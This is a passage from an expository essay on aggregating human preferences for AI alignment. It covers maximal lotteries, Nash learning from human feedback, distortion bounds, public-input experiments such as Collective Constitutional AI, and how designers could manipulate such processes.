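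Each response wins under one of the three rules, though all three count every rater equally. So even when everyone accepts equal weights, the weights alone don't determine which response wins.

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings. A developer could avoid its impossibility result by averaging scores that meant the same thing for every person, but separately fitted reward models don't provide a common scale.

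### Choosing by lottery

A language model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer, so the collective choice can be a set of probabilities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends replacing RLHF with the rule that Khalaf and colleagues used to compare language models. Let M(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p such that, for every other set q,

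sum over y and z of p(y) × q(z) × M(y, z) ≥ 0

This means that no other set would beat p more than half the time on average.

If one response beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery always picks it. If the majority votes form a cycle, the lottery divides its probability among the responses in the cycle. For the 23 raters, it gives Y 64%, X 27% and Z 9%. It uses each pair's win rate but not how often the pair appears in the data, which is an arbitrary influence on Borda count. In the colour example, it always picks blue, however often green is drawn for comparison.

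Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery without first scoring each response. It treats training as a game in which two policies each write a response, and the policy whose response raters prefer wins. Halpern and colleagues describe how a policy can learn by playing against versions of itself until no other policy would beat it more than half the time.

In practice, this training also penalizes drift from the starting model, and the penalty can move the result far from the maximal lottery. In the A, B, C example with a 70% majority, the maximal lottery always picks A. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 5, Nash learning instead gives about 58% A, 25% B and 17% C. Ordinary reward training gave A in 94% of answers at the same β. A weaker penalty would bring Nash learning closer to always answering A, so this result doesn't make it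 more pluralistic in principle.

The best argument for maximal lotteries is a theorem cited in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Among rules that produce probabilities, only maximal lotteries satisfy versions of Arrow's main requirements adapted to lotteries. But a much simpler rule, which draws a rater at random for each answer and gives that rater's favourite response, has advantages that maximal lotteries lack.

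| | Maximal lottery | Randomly drawn rater |
|---|---|---|
| Result in the 70–30 example | A 100% | A 70%, C 30% |
| Always picks a response that beats every other by majority vote | Yes | No |
| Gives each group's favourite its share of the answers | No | Yes |
| Never rewards misreporting | No | Yes |

Raters can't gain by lying under the second rule, because a rater's answers matter only if that rater is drawn, and a rater who is drawn gets their favourite by naming it.

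Under maximal lotteries, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 40% of raters rank X above Y above Z, 35% rank Y above X above Z, and 25% rank Z above X above Y. Majorities prefer X to Y and X to Z, so the lottery always picks X. If the second group falsely ranks Z above X, Z now beats X, while Y still beats Z and X still beats Y. The lottery then picks X 50% of the time, Y 20% and Z 30%. If members of the second group value Y at 1, X at 0.2 and Z at 0, misreporting raises their average from 0.2 to 0.3.

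Neither rule ever picks B in the running example, although B has the highest average score when the groups are weighted equally, so a developer who values compromise might reject both. The theorems show what each rule gives up. Someone who thinks a 70% majority should decide can still defend the maximal lottery, and someone who thinks a 30% minority should prevail 30% of the time can defend the random draw.

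### How much satisfaction can comparisons guarantee?

A developer could instead judge rules by how satisfied they leave people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much satisfaction a method can lose because it sees only people's choices. They assume that each person's satisfaction with a response, u, lies between 0 and 1, and that the person chooses y over z with probability

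σ(η × (u(y) − u(z)))

where σ is the logistic function and η measures how closely choices follow satisfaction. If η is 5, someone who would be 0.2 more satisfied with y chooses it 73% of the time.

They define a method's distortion as the highest average satisfaction that any policy could achieve, divided by the average that the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always does as well as possible. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

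(η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

even with unlimited people. When η is 5, this comes to about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average.

The loss occurs because choices understate strong preferences. Suppose a fifth of users would score response X at 1 and response Y at 0, while everyone else would score X at 0 and Y at 0.11. With η at 5, the first group almost always chooses X, but the others choose Y only 63% of the time. Y wins 50.9% of all comparisons, so a maximal lottery always picks it. Average satisfaction is then 0.088, whereas always picking X would give 0.2.

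Maximal lotteries achieve the lowest distortion that the theorem allows. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high when η is large. With such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η, and it can be unbounded at a given η if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently. Nash learning's guarantee still holds under the same limit, whatever the starting model.

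If a developer wants high average satisfaction and has only anonymous comparisons, these results are a good reason to prefer Nash learning. But they describe worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning would do better on typical data.

Defining distortion also involves choosing weights. Gölz and colleagues give everyone equal weight in the average and assume that a score of 1 means the same for each person. In the running example, always answering A gives the highest possible average, so nothing is lost by this measure, even though the minority gets 0. A supporter of the max-min rule would measure the loss differently and could recommend another method.

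### Asking the public

If several rules are defensible, the people affected could choose between them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a developer could draw a representative sample of those people, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let them elect representatives. It could also let each person hand their vote to someone they trust, who could pass it on again. Small children and animals would need others to represent them.

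Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a version of this in 2023 and published it as *Collective Constitutional AI* in 2024. About 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers kept principles that had support in both.

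Participants voted on the principles, but the organisers chose how to measure support across groups. They multiplied the groups' rates of agreement, which gives a small group much more influence than a simple vote would. Suppose the groups make up 70% and 30% of participants. One principle has the support of 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller, and another has the support of 65% of each. The first wins a simple vote by 75% to 65%. The second wins when the rates are multiplied, because 0.65 × 0.65 is about 0.42 and 0.9 × 0.4 is 0.36.

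About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The researchers trained one model on each set. The public's model showed less social bias across nine categories and performed similarly on language and mathematics. The lower bias is encouraging, but a bias test doesn't measure whether the model followed the participants' wishes. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

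In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank responses to contested requests, then compared their rankings with its *Model Spec*. Participants mostly agreed with the existing rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others.

Both companies kept the final decision, so the participants were closer to advisers than to representatives with authority. A company could instead let an assembly choose between three weightings and commit in advance to use the winner. Coyne considers the objection that raters can't have independent authority when designers set up the whole process, and replies that organisations can delegate power and then not interfere, as governments do when they create independent agencies to supervise them.

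### Who chooses the choosers?

Another vote can't settle who sits in such an assembly or how it votes, because somebody has to set up that vote too. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) borrows the term "democratic imposition problem" for the difficulty of keeping a process legitimate when its designers must impose some values to start it.

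Letting the 23 raters vote on which of the three rules to adopt would not settle the choice if each rater ranks the rules by the responses they would select. Borda count would select Z, instant runoff X and ranked pairs Y, so the ballots would match the ones the raters cast on the responses. Whichever rule the raters used to count the ballots would therefore win, and another vote about the rules would repeat the result.

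One could reply that a procedure can be fair without being neutral or having been chosen by an earlier vote. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025), among others, want AI systems to follow principles that come from fair deliberation. Supporters of this approach can admit that somebody must design the first assembly and still defend the design by showing that it treats people as equals, gives them time and information, and lets them change the rules later.

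This reply is persuasive within its scope. No country's first election law came from an election held under that law, yet some election laws are much fairer than others. A rule that gave the developer's ballot more weight than everyone else's combined could also win a vote held under that same rule, but the other raters would have an obvious complaint that they could not make about Borda count, instant runoff or ranked pairs.

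The reply is weaker for people who expect to lose every time. If the 70% majority in the running example controls the assembly, it can choose population weights, which select A, and reject every later proposal to change them. Minority members may have little reason to accept the outcome, even if they had a fair chance to speak. A designer can prevent this by requiring both groups to support the weights, but must decide before the first meeting which groups get a veto.

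### Manipulating the process

Having several fair procedures to choose from also lets designers cheat. Seth Baum points out that a designer can work out which defensible option would produce the result they want, then present it as a matter of principle. In the running example, a developer who wants A can appeal to one person, one vote; one who wants B, to equality between groups; and one who wants C, to the protection of minorities. Each argument is respectable, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which developer was sincere.

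A designer can also use cruder methods, such as giving a say only to likely allies, asking loaded questions or drawing group boundaries to favour one side, as politicians do with electoral districts. Outsiders can hack the system or put pressure on its designers. Seth Baum compares the worst cases to the sham elections of authoritarian governments, which make a decision look legitimate after the rulers have already made it.

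Even a perfectly representative sample of living people can reflect past injustice. Seth Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the world's population today if they had not suffered genocide. The sample gives their values less weight than they would otherwise have had because so many of their ancestors were killed. If AI systems ever counted as members of society, someone could gain votes by making copies of one.

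Some attempts to influence the result are legitimate. Teaching ethics and campaigning for a group's right to vote both change people's values. A developer therefore needs a standard for telling good influence from bad. Seth Baum argues that this standard can't come from the combined values that people are trying to influence. He suggests asking whether the existing process permits the attempt, whether it improves how the process counts people and their views, and whether an independent moral theory supports it.

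These tests can give different results. If only living adults count, killing opponents doesn't change the counting rules, so it passes the second test. The grounds for prohibiting it have to come from the law or an independent moral theory. A public process for choosing weights therefore depends on some protections that the participants can't vote away.

A developer can make the subtler forms of manipulation harder by publishing the sample, the questions and the voting rule before anyone knows which responses they favour. Outsiders could then check whether the developer kept to the plan, but publishing it would not stop a designer who can predict the result. An independent body could draw the sample and choose the rule, but the developer or a government would have to appoint that body.
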